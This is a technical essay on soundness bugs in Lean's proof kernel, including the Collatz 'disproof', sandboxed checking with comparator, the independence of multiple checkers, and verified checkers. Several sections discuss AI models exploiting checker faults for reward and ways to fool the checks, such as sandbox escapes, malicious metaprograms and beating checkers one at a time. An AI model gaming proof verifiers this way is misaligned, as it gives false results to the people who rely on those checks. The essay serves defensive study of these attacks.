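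According to Brossard, de Moura commented after the Collatz case that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that this would keep happening. His comment is about ability. It fits what Selsam's and Stérin's agents did on request, but it could be true even if no agent had ever exploited a bug unasked. The Collatz case itself is poor evidence of unprompted cheating, since the Lean 4.32.2 notes credit Kumar, not his model, with discovering the bug.

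There is good evidence that models in training exploit faults around the kernel without being asked, but there is no public case of a model exploiting a bug in the kernel itself. The lack of a public case is not reassuring, because until recently models seem to have been too weak to find such bugs even on request, and a company that caught its model exploiting one would not have to tell anyone.

### Search, accident and recall

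A model could come to exploit a soundness bug in three ways. It may *search deliberately*, having worked out that a fault in the checker would let its output pass. It may find the bug *by accident* during a sincere attempt, after which the reward reinforces the exploit. Or it may *recall* a published bug report from its training data or find one on the web.

It is getting easier for a model to recall a known soundness bug instead of finding a new one. Eight days after the Collatz "disproof" appeared, a bug report, a minimal example and a packaged demonstration were public. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares Lean checkers, also publishes test cases based on fixed bugs. One such page, Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, shows how a long list of checkers respond to an input based on the equality-cache bug. This material helps people who write checkers, but it will probably also be in future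 models' training data. If a developer then trains one of those models against an old version of Lean, the chance of an exploit per attempt could be far higher than one in a million, because the model wouldn't have to discover the bug itself.

The three routes should leave different traces:

| | Deliberate search | Accident | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exploit | Reads the checker's code or submits odd test inputs | Makes ordinary proof attempts | Does little testing, or looks up a bug report |
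| Form of the exploit | Has little to do with the theorem | Sits inside an apparently sincere proof | Resembles a published example |
| A bug that nobody has published | Can find it | Can find it | Cannot find it |
| After a fix | Looks for another bug | Stops as the reward disappears | Tries the old exploit or another published one |

No single trace is conclusive. A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, and in DeepSeek's case outsiders had not seen the reasoning when they discussed the fault. Dates are more reliable. If a bug was first reported after a model's training data ended, and the model had no web access, it can't have recalled that report. Rute wrote in May 2025 that he didn't know whether anyone had known of the `apply?` bug before DeepSeek's model used it, which makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nor does it show whether the model found the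 bug by search or by accident, although people use `apply?` when they are stuck, so a model might well hit on it by accident.

Training logs would be better evidence of how a model found an exploit. If it searched deliberately, the logs should show rejected inputs that vary one strange feature, and such searches should be more common when theorems are too hard for the model. If it found the exploit by accident, the first success should be isolated among unrelated attempts, and the exploit should then spread over the following training steps. If it produced a complete and intricate exploit on its first try, it most likely recalled it.

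Researchers could also remove one check from a private copy of Lean's kernel, tell nobody, and train a model against it on a mixture of provable and unprovable statements, with no instruction to look for bugs. If the model exploited the gap, it could not be recalling something it had read, and researchers could tell from its earlier attempts whether it had been probing the kernel or trying to prove the theorem. If it never exploited the gap in ten million attempts, that would suggest a chance per attempt below about one in three million for that bug and that model, which would at least give a first number for p.

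## Isolating the check and hardening the kernel

Nobody knows how many bugs remain in Lean's kernel, so its developers try to make the unknown ones harder to exploit. They keep untrusted code away from the kernel and have made the kernel reject more kinds of unusual input, including some that nobody has managed to exploit.

### Why compiling an untrusted proof is unsafe

Compiling a Lean file runs its metaprograms in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious metaprogram can use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel never checked.

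Code that runs while a proof compiles can also write to the disk. Suppose a prize committee keeps the official statement of a problem in one file and compiles a contestant's proof on the same computer. The contestant's code could replace the official statement with the easier one the contestant proved, so the two would match when the committee compared them. According to Lean's manual, once an attacker's code has compromised a computer, "no further meaningful checks are possible".

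### How comparator isolates the check

In a May 2025 thread, Rute set out the basic remedy, in which one party writes a reference statement and an untrusted party supplies only the proof. The Lean FRO built its official tool, comparator, on this principle for AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. In December 2025 Rute still considered it "at best, in beta", but by February 2026 Johan Commelin was recommending it on Lean's chat server for AI-generated proofs.

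The tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, on Lean's package index, describes the procedure:

1. A trusted person writes a *challenge file*, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. They also list the axioms that a proof may use. This prevents the prover from choosing an easier theorem.
2. Comparator compiles and exports the challenge before it touches the solution, so any code in the solution runs too late to change the reference copy.
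3. It compiles the solution in landrun, a sandbox that allows writing only to the project's build directory and the system's device files. Metaprograms still run, but they can't rewrite the challenge file or reach the kernel that will do the final check.
4. A program called lean4export, also in the sandbox, turns the compiled solution into a proof export. Comparator avoids loading compiled files itself, because Lean copies them straight into memory and follows the pointers inside, so a corrupted file could attack whatever program reads it.
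5. Comparator checks that the solution's theorem matches the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses. This catches a missing theorem, a plus sign that means multiplication, and Meituan's example of a constant changed from 2025 to 15.
6. It works out from the exported data which axioms the proof uses. A hidden `sorry`, an invented axiom or an unapproved use of native evaluation fails here.
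7. The kernel checks the exported solution from the beginning. A theorem that a metaprogram slipped past the kernel in the sandbox now has to pass like any other.

The string bug shows why step 6 matters. In Trail of Bits' screenshot, Lean's editor displays blue check marks beside the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the proof depends on an extra axiom.

The procedure also reduces how much a person has to read. One library on Reservoir contains a proof of a theorem about unit distances, with instructions to audit only the challenge file, which defines the unit-distance count and states the theorem. Readers who agree with that file don't need to read the proof code.

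Comparator's guarantee no longer holds if the user has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, even just to see whether it works. The guarantee also depends on the security of the sandbox, landrun, which has a known vulnerability that Linux 7.1 will fix. Until then, according to the documentation, users should run comparator inside a second layer of restrictions. Landrun also lets the solution read the entire file system, including the user's private files.

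Some challenges require the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose the solver must supply a statement P and prove that P is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Whoever set the challenge hopes the solver will choose "true" or "false" for P, but the solver can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator will accept this, so its documentation requires a person or another program to inspect every such definition.

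### What simpler checks miss

Lean's manual presents its checks as a ladder, with comparator at the top. SafeVerify, a community tool, fits just below it:

| Check | What it adds | What can still fool it |
|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms behind a theorem | A metaprogram that changes the output |
| lean4checker | Runs the compiled proofs through the kernel again | A changed statement, or a corrupted compiled file |
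| SafeVerify | Compares the compiled solution with a compiled reference | A corrupted compiled file, or a dishonest import |
| comparator | Compiles in a sandbox and checks a proof export | A kernel bug that plain data can trigger, or a sandbox escape |

For someone verifying their own work, the checks in the upper rows of the table are usually enough. Lean4checker also catches accidental faults, such as a bug in how Lean tracks proofs it processes in parallel. Its developers recommend running it automatically whenever a project changes.

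SafeVerify catches a changed statement, which lean4checker doesn't check for. But both tools read compiled files, so the submission's code has already run during compilation before they check it. SafeVerify's documentation on Reservoir therefore suggests compiling in a sandbox first. In November 2025, Rute pointed out that SafeVerify also trusts any files the proof imports. He thought comparator handled them correctly.

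Hanson's bogus January 2026 proof of Fermat's theorem, which passed SafeVerify, relied on a natural number that a metaprogram had corrupted in memory. A compiled file can preserve that corruption because it is close to a copy of the memory. Exporting the proof should remove the corruption, because the export writes the number out as data and the next program builds a new number from that data.

### Which kernel bugs isolation stops

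The labels in Lean's notes to version 4.33.0 show which soundness bugs affected people who used comparator:

| Fix | Fault | Affected comparator users? |
|---|---|---|
| #14498 | Free variables in opaque definitions | No |
| #14609 | A fault in the module system | No |
| #14616 | Names that clash with the kernel's internal names | No |
| #14577 | Unchecked arguments in nested inductive types (the Collatz bug) | Yes |
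| #14613 | Universe levels that can simplify to Prop | Yes |
| #14607 | Further gaps in the checks on free variables (possible bug) | No |

Exploiting the Collatz bug required a metaprogram, but the sandbox didn't stop the attack because the metaprogram only had to build a malformed definition. That definition was ordinary data, and the export carried it out of the sandbox to a kernel that lacked the same check. The elaborator's checks don't help here, because comparator starts from the compiled result.

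An isolated kernel must handle any definition that the export format can express, including many that nobody could write in ordinary Lean. Users can also have nanoda repeat the check.

The labels are good evidence for isolation, but they don't predict what share of future bugs it will stop, because they cover only six bugs and someone who knows that a target uses comparator will look for bugs that survive export. The Lean 4.34.0 notes don't repeat the labels, but they say the three bugs from OpenAI's models matter when people check proofs from untrusted sources, which is comparator's purpose.

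### Making the kernel more suspicious

Only the kernel or another checker can stop a bug that survives export. Lean's developers have therefore added checks that repeat work the kernel should already have done correctly.

One of these (#14808) covers the recursors that the kernel generates, which it used to install unchecked. In the example from the equality-cache bug, a faulty recursor returned a function instead of a proof. Functions have types too, so checking only that the result had *some* type would have missed the error. The new check requires the result to have the recursor's declared return type.

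The new check would probably have blocked the exploit even if nobody had noticed the fault in the cache. This isn't certain, because the check relies on the same equality test that the cache had made unreliable. The check takes some extra computation but rejects only definitions that were already malformed.

The kernel also rejects more definitions at the outset. An inductive type may now refer to itself only with the parameters and universe levels from its own declaration (#14582). Lean's elaborator already enforced this rule, so the change can affect only metaprograms that send definitions directly to the kernel. The fix for clashing names (#14616) reserves `_nested` for the kernel, so anyone who had used it in a name has to change that name.

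The 128 MB limit on numbers (#14849) also guards against short proofs that require enormous calculations. A proof can start with 2 and square it 40 times in a few lines, but the result takes up about 137 gigabytes. The kernel now stops after about 30 squarings, when the number has more than 300 million decimal digits. Few users will therefore notice the limit, and those who do can raise it with a setting.

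A limit on recursion (#13956) will affect more people. The kernel used to fail on deeply nested expressions when it ran out of stack memory, the size of which varies between computers, so a proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The kernel now stops at a fixed depth, which makes the outcome the same everywhere, but some legitimate projects have to raise the limit to compile.

### Taking features out of the kernel

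Each of these checks adds code to a kernel that is supposed to be small. Lean's developers could also simplify the logic, so that the kernel has fewer features that could contain bugs.

Nested inductive types are an obvious candidate. If a type Foo contains an optional Foo, the kernel currently generates an auxiliary type for "optional Foo" and works with that. De Moura traces the Collatz bug to this translation, which dropped some arguments from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. Lean could instead do the translation before the kernel, defining OptionFoo alongside Foo, and the kernel would check both as ordinary types. A mistake in the translation might then produce a wrong or rejected definition, but it should not produce a proof of False.

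Joachim Breitner and others discussed this kind of translation on Lean's chat server in July 2024. An experimental version did not yet work on truly complex examples, but participants were optimistic that the method could handle most, and perhaps all, cases. Honest users could end up with slower or more restricted definitions, as they did in Lean 3.

Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, constructs its inductive types outside the kernel from more basic definitions. After the Collatz case, Paulson titled a Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might discover "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

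The Lean FRO's roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 promises further checks on the kernel but doesn't mention a simpler logic.

### What isolation costs honest users

Running Comparator takes more effort than looking at the check marks. When Hanson tried it in January 2026, he got an error about incompatible files. The project, comparator and lean4export all had to use the same version of Lean, and he still got the error after he believed he had matched all three.

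It is also slower, which matters mainly in training. The documentation for Axiom Math's *comparator*, an online checking service, describes the service as a slower, more thorough version of the company's ordinary check.

Strict matching can also reject valid proofs. Rute warned that such tools sometimes fail a proof over a tiny difference in syntax, and in the same discussion Eric Wieser added that even identical text can mean different things in different files. A person checking a single proof can sort this out, but in training, a model whose valid proof was rejected would get no reward for it.

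However, people do use comparator for ordinary tasks. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which marks students' homework, now confirms its grades with comparator instead of relying on the process that compiled the homework.

The Lean FRO plans to make external checking routine by including comparator with Lean and adding a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and checks it again with the official kernel or another one. It also plans an option to compile a project without any kernel check, leaving that entirely to `lake check`. This would make it clearer what compilation guarantees, but the proofs of users who forget to run `lake check` would not be checked by any kernel.

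### From bug report to patched kernel

Thirteen days after their same-day fix for the Collatz bug, Lean's developers hardened the surrounding code in version 4.33.0.

News of the fix took longer to reach security teams, which rely on CVE numbers to identify publicly known software vulnerabilities. The CVE entry for the Collatz bug, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), appeared on 20 August, 23 days after the fix. It lists every version before 4.32.2 and the first release candidate for 4.33.0 as affected, so a user who had moved to the newest test version still had the bug.

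Old versions can stay in use for a long time. According to Axiom Math's documentation, its comparator service supports only Lean 4.21.0. If that is still true, the service isolates proofs carefully and then passes them to a kernel with a published soundness bug.

The entry gives the bug a severity score of 6.8 out of 10, which reflects a serious loss of integrity in Lean itself but no effect on other systems. That is reasonable for a standard scale, but it leaves out what happens when people act on a false theorem. A laboratory that uses Lean's verdict as a reward or a safety check should treat such a bug as more serious than its score.

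Security researchers usually tell developers about a vulnerability privately and give them time to fix it. The Collatz bug became public before the developers were told. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the "disproof" in the launch of his company, which works with a rival checker he co-wrote. The disproof was online for three days before the developers received a bug report, which was also public.

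Publicizing a soundness bug does less harm than publicizing a bug that exposes passwords. Anyone can recheck old proofs with the patched kernel, and developers of other checkers can find out at once whether they made the same mistake. But a competition may already have paid a prize for the exploit, or a training run may have rewarded it.

Lean Eval is a public leaderboard for difficult formalization problems. Under its security policy, from Lean's GitHub organization, leanprover, anyone who finds a way to get credit for an unproved theorem, escape the sandbox or read another contestant's private work should report it privately by emailing the maintainers. Lean's developers could adopt the same rule for kernel bugs that survive export, and publish the details once a fix is out.

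Regression tests help keep a fixed bug from coming back. The Lean Kernel Arena, which opened in April 2026, runs such tests on many checkers, so a new checker can benefit from mistakes in older ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* includes results for tests called `nested-nonuniform-param` and `vanishing-occurrence`, which seem to correspond to the faults behind the new rule for inductive types (#14582).

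All of this work depends on Lean FRO, a small non-profit. Its *About* page reports that in July 2026 Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest single donation in the organization's history. Harmonic, which trains its own Lean prover, began donating in February. In the Lean Language Reference's notes to version 4.32.2, Lean FRO promises to invest in more hardening, testing and independent checkers.

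Isolation could help Rocq's developers less. Stérin's search found two guard-checker bugs that need only ordinary definitions, and a sandbox would not have stopped them.

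## Whether several independent checkers fail together

Isolation doesn't help when plain data can trigger a kernel bug. The usual remedy is to run a second checker written by someone else on the same proof export and accept the proof only if both checkers accept it.

### What a second checker adds

Let F₁ be the set of invalid proofs that the first checker accepts, and F₂ the set that the second accepts. If a proof must pass both, the only invalid proofs that get through are those in F₁ ∩ F₂. Adding a third checker can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If F₂ contains all of F₁, the second checker catches none of the invalid proofs that the first accepts.

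Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the invalid proofs it receives. The chance that both accept the same one is

P(the first accepts it) × P(the second accepts it, given that the first did)

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in 10,000 false claims. If they fail independently, both will accept one false claim in 100 million. If the second checker errs in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both will accept one in 100,000, which is a thousand times as many. Testing the checkers separately would not reveal the difference, because each checker's own error rate is the same in both cases.

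Using several independent checkers is a form of *N-version programming*, which usually means running several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Proof checking can use a stricter rule, accepting a proof only if every checker does, because rejecting a proof is rarely dangerous. Swedish State Railways used a similar rule around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned the signals red.

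### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Hardware engineers have good reason to expect copies of a machine part to fail independently, because the copies wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't immediately follow for software, which fails because of design mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference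 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs (a figure implied by the paper's test statistic). They did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed together far more often than the average pair. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of common failures would have been less than one. Program 20 could have exposed program 8's failures only where the two gave different wrong answers.

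Some faults were slips, such as forgetting to set a function's result on one path, but the shared faults mostly came from misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

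Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that students had written the programs by a "casual programming process" and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that a NASA group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs, using a method close to the critics' own.

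The critics also cited a UCLA study that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults from their own experiment in detail.

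Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a joint failure does harm only if the wrong outputs are similar. This objection is partly valid for the launch program, which produced 241 results for each input, so versions that failed together could still give different outputs. It doesn't hold for proof checkers, because all checkers that let a false theorem through give the same wrong answer, "accept".

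Knight and Leveson found that redundancy still helped. When they combined programs in groups of three, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been expected to fall by a factor of several hundred. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

Testing cannot realistically show that two checkers fail together no more than once in 100 million cases, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million random invalid proofs without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue more generally that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high.

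### When someone is searching

All of these figures describe random inputs. Someone searching for a false accept cares about whether the overlap contains any invalid proofs and how hard one is to find, and much less about whether it contains one invalid proof in 100,000 or one in 100 million.

The arithmetic still partly applies to a model that finds bugs only by chance. Ten million random invalid proofs would produce about 0.1 joint false accepts at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one. But a model that understands the checkers can work on them one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a bug in either checker costs $10,000. Because these costs add instead of multiplying as the probabilities did, finding a bug in each checker costs $20,000, plus the cost of combining the two in a single file.

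It can be difficult to exploit bugs in two checkers with a single file. A file that exploits a bug in the first checker contains something invalid, and a second checker without that bug should reject it. Two checkers can therefore both have bugs even if no invalid file passes both.

The harness can make it harder to find an input that fools every checker by returning only "pass" or "fail". If it also shows each checker's verdict, a model in training can learn to fool them one at a time. Hiding the individual verdicts won't stop anyone who can run the checkers privately, which is easy when their code is public.

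### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Paulson's post on Machine Logic jokingly announced that the conjecture had "just been refuted" and that nanoda had double-checked the proof, then told readers that the proof was wrong.

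According to de Moura, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False three days later and opened issue #14576. Lean's developers released the fix the same day.

The fault was in the treatment of nested inductive types. For example, imagine a type of labelled lists, `Labelled A n`, where A is the type of the items and n is a number that serves as a label. Nothing inside the list mentions n, which makes it a *phantom* parameter. Now define a tree in which each node holds a labelled list of smaller trees:

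1. The definition mentions `Labelled Tree n`, so the kernel has to deal with a list type that contains the new tree type.
2. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for these lists and checks that type.
3. The contents of the list don't mention the label, so the label disappears from the auxiliary type.
4. The kernel never checks the label. The definition could have an expression there that isn't a number, or that makes no sense at all.

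An expression with the wrong type in that position was enough to derive False. After the fix, the kernel checks such parameters too.

Nanoda already checked them, but the bad expression got past it through an unrelated bug in projections. A projection names the type of the record it reads from, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug.

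### How an unchecked term leads to a second bug

Many kernel bugs make a checker accept one kind of wrong input. A second checker will reject that input unless it has nearly the same bug. The Collatz bug was more useful to an attacker because the kernel skipped an expression. The attacker could put anything there, including an expression chosen to exploit a different checker.

F₁ contained invalid files with every kind of bad expression in the skipped position, so it overlapped with F₂ as soon as nanoda accepted any suitable bad expression. The official kernel did not check that position, so only nanoda could catch the error. The Lean Language Reference warns that the same method can reach unrelated bugs in other external checkers.

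A third checker would have helped only if it examined the skipped expression and rejected it. Lean4lean would not have helped, because it had the same gap as the official kernel. Someone who ran all three programs would have seen all three accept, even though only one had checked that expression.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. This conclusion is fair, because the updated nanoda does not have the projection bug. But an attacker can learn one of the two necessary bugs from a public report about one checker and use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

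### Coincidence, training data or stronger models

Kumar attributes the timing of the two bugs to coincidence, while Breitner attributes it to the arrival of stronger models. Hulin's bug gives Breitner's explanation some support. A model helped to find that bug too, and the Lean Language Reference's note on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) dates the fix to three days before Kumar published his proof.

People could have found two bugs in the same week by coincidence, but coincidence doesn't explain why Kumar's file contained an expression that got past the old version of nanoda. Either the model drew on the public report of nanoda's bug, which Kumar cannot rule out, or somebody tried expressions on nanoda until one passed. The second would have been easy, since anyone can run nanoda. Logs of the model's web searches and test runs would probably show which happened.

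Kumar used the "disproof" to publicize his company. A private report to Lean's developers would have led to the same fix. It would have been a less memorable demonstration that one file can pass two kernels, but Kumar could have published the demonstration after the fix. His commercial interest is a reason to carefully examine his claims about the rival checker his company works with, but not to doubt the bug, which Gopinathan's reduction showed was real.

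### A fault that nanoda shared and one that it caught

The Collatz exploit needed two bugs, but a few weeks later Daniel Selsam's work with OpenAI's internal models exposed a bug that Lean's official kernel and nanoda shared (#14807).

Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. The statement "some whole number is less than 2" can be proved using either 0 or 1 as the example. If a user could extract the number from a proof, these two equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore rejects attempts to extract such data from a proof, although it allows the same operation on an ordinary record.

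To apply this rule, the kernel has to determine whether a value's type is a statement. It did so by simplifying an expression and looking for Prop, the level where Lean keeps statements. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not being a statement and allowed the data to be read. The fix makes the kernel stop with an error instead.

According to Lean's release notes, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, so the exploit didn't need a second bug to pass both checkers. The developers believe lean4lean was not affected. They also found the old version of the test copied into another file of the official kernel, where it needed a separate fix (#14843). Copying code can therefore spread a fault within a program as well as between programs.

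The result for lean4lean is surprising, since it is the least independent of the three. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Yet it was apparently the only one of the three that would have caught this fault:

| Fault | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter (#14576) | Affected | Not affected | Affected |
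| Reading data out of a proof (#14807) | Affected | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Equality cache (#14806) | Affected | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Overflowing reference count (#14838) | Affected | Not affected | Uses the same runtime |

The last two faults came from ways of making a program fast or managing its memory, where developers of separate checkers can easily make different choices. The fault in #14807 came from deciding what to do when a computation gives no clear answer, and two careful programmers could well make the same wrong decision. This contrast resembles the one between slips and misunderstandings in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but four bugs are too few to establish a pattern. Lean's developers have not explained why nanoda had the fault.

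### The Lean Kernel Arena

In January 2026, Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena, which compares checkers on the same proof exports and was then still under construction. It had five checkers in February (Breitner, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). By 28 November it listed 36 entries in 14 languages, including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting system TeX.

The tests then included 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no expected answer. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. No entry accepted `proj-of-stuck-prop`, a test whose name matches the fault in #14807, so the tests help remove known faults from many checkers.

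There are fewer than 36 independent checkers. Grouping entries that share a name, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, leaves 28. Checkers with different names and languages may still share a design. Con-ron is written in Rust, con-agua in assembly language and con-leche in Lean, and all three decline the same nine tests.

The results also make it possible to count overlaps directly:

| Pair of entries | Invalid tests the first accepts | Invalid tests the second accepts | Accepted by both |
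|---|---|---|---|
| metalean-slow and metalean-fast | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| nanoclo and lazylean | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| nanoclo and rpylean | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Running metalean-fast alongside metalean-slow would not stop any of the invalid proofs that metalean-slow accepts, while running rpylean alongside nanoclo would stop both of the invalid proofs that nanoclo accepts. The overlap between nanoclo and lazylean is harder to explain, because one is written in Rust and the other in C++. If errors were spread independently over the 97 tests, the expected overlap would be about 0.06 tests. But the tests aren't a random sample, because people wrote many of them to expose known weaknesses.

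Six entries under four different names, including vow-lean-kernel, accepted the same invalid test, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the same version accepted two of the invalid tests.

### What the checkers have in common

Developers of Lean checkers have little to work from except the official kernel. Breitner wrote in January that there was "not much more to rely on for a specification", and in February he asked whether checkers should reproduce all of the kernel's odd behaviour. At the time, the checker nanoda accepted declarations labelled as theorems even when they didn't state a proposition. Nobody could use this to prove False, but Breitner thought it best for the checkers to agree, and Bailey added the official kernel's check to nanoda.

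That change was harmless, and agreement makes the results easier to compare. But an author who resolves every unclear case by looking at the official kernel will also copy its mistakes. A written specification would reduce the need to do this, although an error in the specification could affect every checker that followed it.

The checkers also depend on the same exporter, lean4export, which produces the Arena's test files. If it changed the meaning of a theorem, every checker would examine the wrong statement. People would have trouble noticing because the export format is hard to read. James Hanson, who has found several Lean exploits, counted 572 lines in the export of one elementary fact about addition.

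Sharing a set of tests among checkers removes the faults that somebody thought to test for but leaves the others. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing many versions of a program, as Shape of Code notes, so the number of Lean checkers may keep growing quickly. But if one model writes ten checkers, it may misunderstand the same rule in all ten. Knight and Leveson's experiment, by contrast, used 27 different programmers. The Arena's results don't show how each checker was written, so we can't use them to measure how much independence is lost when the same model writes several.

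Running a second checker now takes fairly little compute. On Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, nanoda took about 16 minutes of processor time in the Arena, against about 34 for the official kernel. Losing valid proofs can be a bigger problem, since a single mistaken rejection blocks a proof that must pass every checker. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid tests, including a large development called `navier-stokes-euler`. A harness could send disagreements to a person instead of rejecting the proof automatically, which would save such proofs and help people notice any checker bugs.

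## Checkers proved correct, and the Riemann hypothesis proof as a test

Running several checkers makes a joint failure less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is right. A *verified checker* comes with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Breitner calls such checkers "the real fix" for the kernel bugs of 2026. In November 2026, a verified checker he had just created helped check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

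### What a correctness theorem says

A correctness theorem for a checker has this form: for every input, if the checker accepts it, then the statement it contains is true in a certain model of the logic. Developers can build the model out of sets:

- A type becomes a set, and an expression of that type becomes a member of the set.
- A true statement becomes a set with exactly one member, and a false statement becomes the empty set.
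- A proof becomes a member of its statement's set.

A proof of False would have to be a member of the empty set, so there can't be one. The developers then show that every step of the checker is consistent with the model. For example, if f is in the set of functions from A to B, and a is in A, then f(a) must be in B.

Proving a checker correct is also a thorough way to look for bugs. In the model, all proofs of a statement are the same object, so no function can return different numbers for them. Anyone trying to prove the code behind #14807 correct would have got stuck at this point.

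The theorem still rests on several assumptions:

- The sets in the model exist.
- The proof assistant that checked the correctness proof did not make a mistake.
- The compiler and the runtime system preserve the behaviour of the source code, unless the theorem covers the machine code.
- The code that reads the export file reads it correctly, unless the theorem covers that too.
- The hardware works.

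The theorem also has to mean what its readers think it means. If it misstates Lean's rules, it is a misformalization, and a flawed checker could satisfy it.

### The Gödel limit

No amount of work removes the first assumption. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with ordinary arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, cannot prove its own consistency. For a Lean checker, the argument goes as follows:

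1. Suppose that Lean proves, with no extra assumptions, that the checker never accepts a proof of False.
2. Suppose that Lean also proves that the checker accepts every proof that Lean's rules allow.
3. Lean has then proved that its own rules never lead to False. By Gödel's theorem, this is possible only if Lean is inconsistent.

The developers must therefore leave out part of the logic or assume something stronger. John Harrison did both in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. He first used HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent when the axiom of infinity is left out. He then added an axiom that supplies a larger set and proved that the full logic is consistent.

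For Lean, the extra assumption comes from set theory. Broekhoff quotes Carneiro's 2019 thesis, which derives Lean's consistency from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with n *inaccessible cardinals* for every whole number n. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, and each one allows for one more of Lean's universe levels. Carneiro calls this assumption relatively weak for its kind. He could not have used a weaker one, because Lean can construct models of ZFC with any given number of inaccessible cardinals. A single proof uses only finitely many universe levels, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

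Carneiro notes that the proof in the thesis does not directly cover Lean 4, the current version, because it has nested inductive types and a rule that treats a record as equal to one rebuilt from its own fields. The proof also relied on unique typing, which he now lists as a conjecture. People who worried about the logic as well as the kernel's code therefore had some reason to. Breitner thought the worry about nested inductive types was out of proportion. He found the theory behind them plausible and expected bugs in the bookkeeping, where the Collatz bug turned out to be.

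### Candle, MetaRocq and lean4lean

Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Its developers used HOL4, another proof assistant in the HOL family, to prove that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. Their proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't make Candle accept a false statement as a theorem. Users still have to trust HOL4, the operating system and the processor. Candle can't check Lean proofs directly, because Candle's logic has no types that depend on values.

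MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a similar project for Rocq. Its developers wrote a type checker in Rocq and proved, also in Rocq, that it accepts exactly the well-typed expressions of a large part of Rocq's logic. Because of Gödel's limit, they assume without proof that every well-typed computation ends. The theorem covers the checker's source code, which they translate into OCaml to run. They have also proved that a central step of the translation, the removal of types and proofs, is correct.

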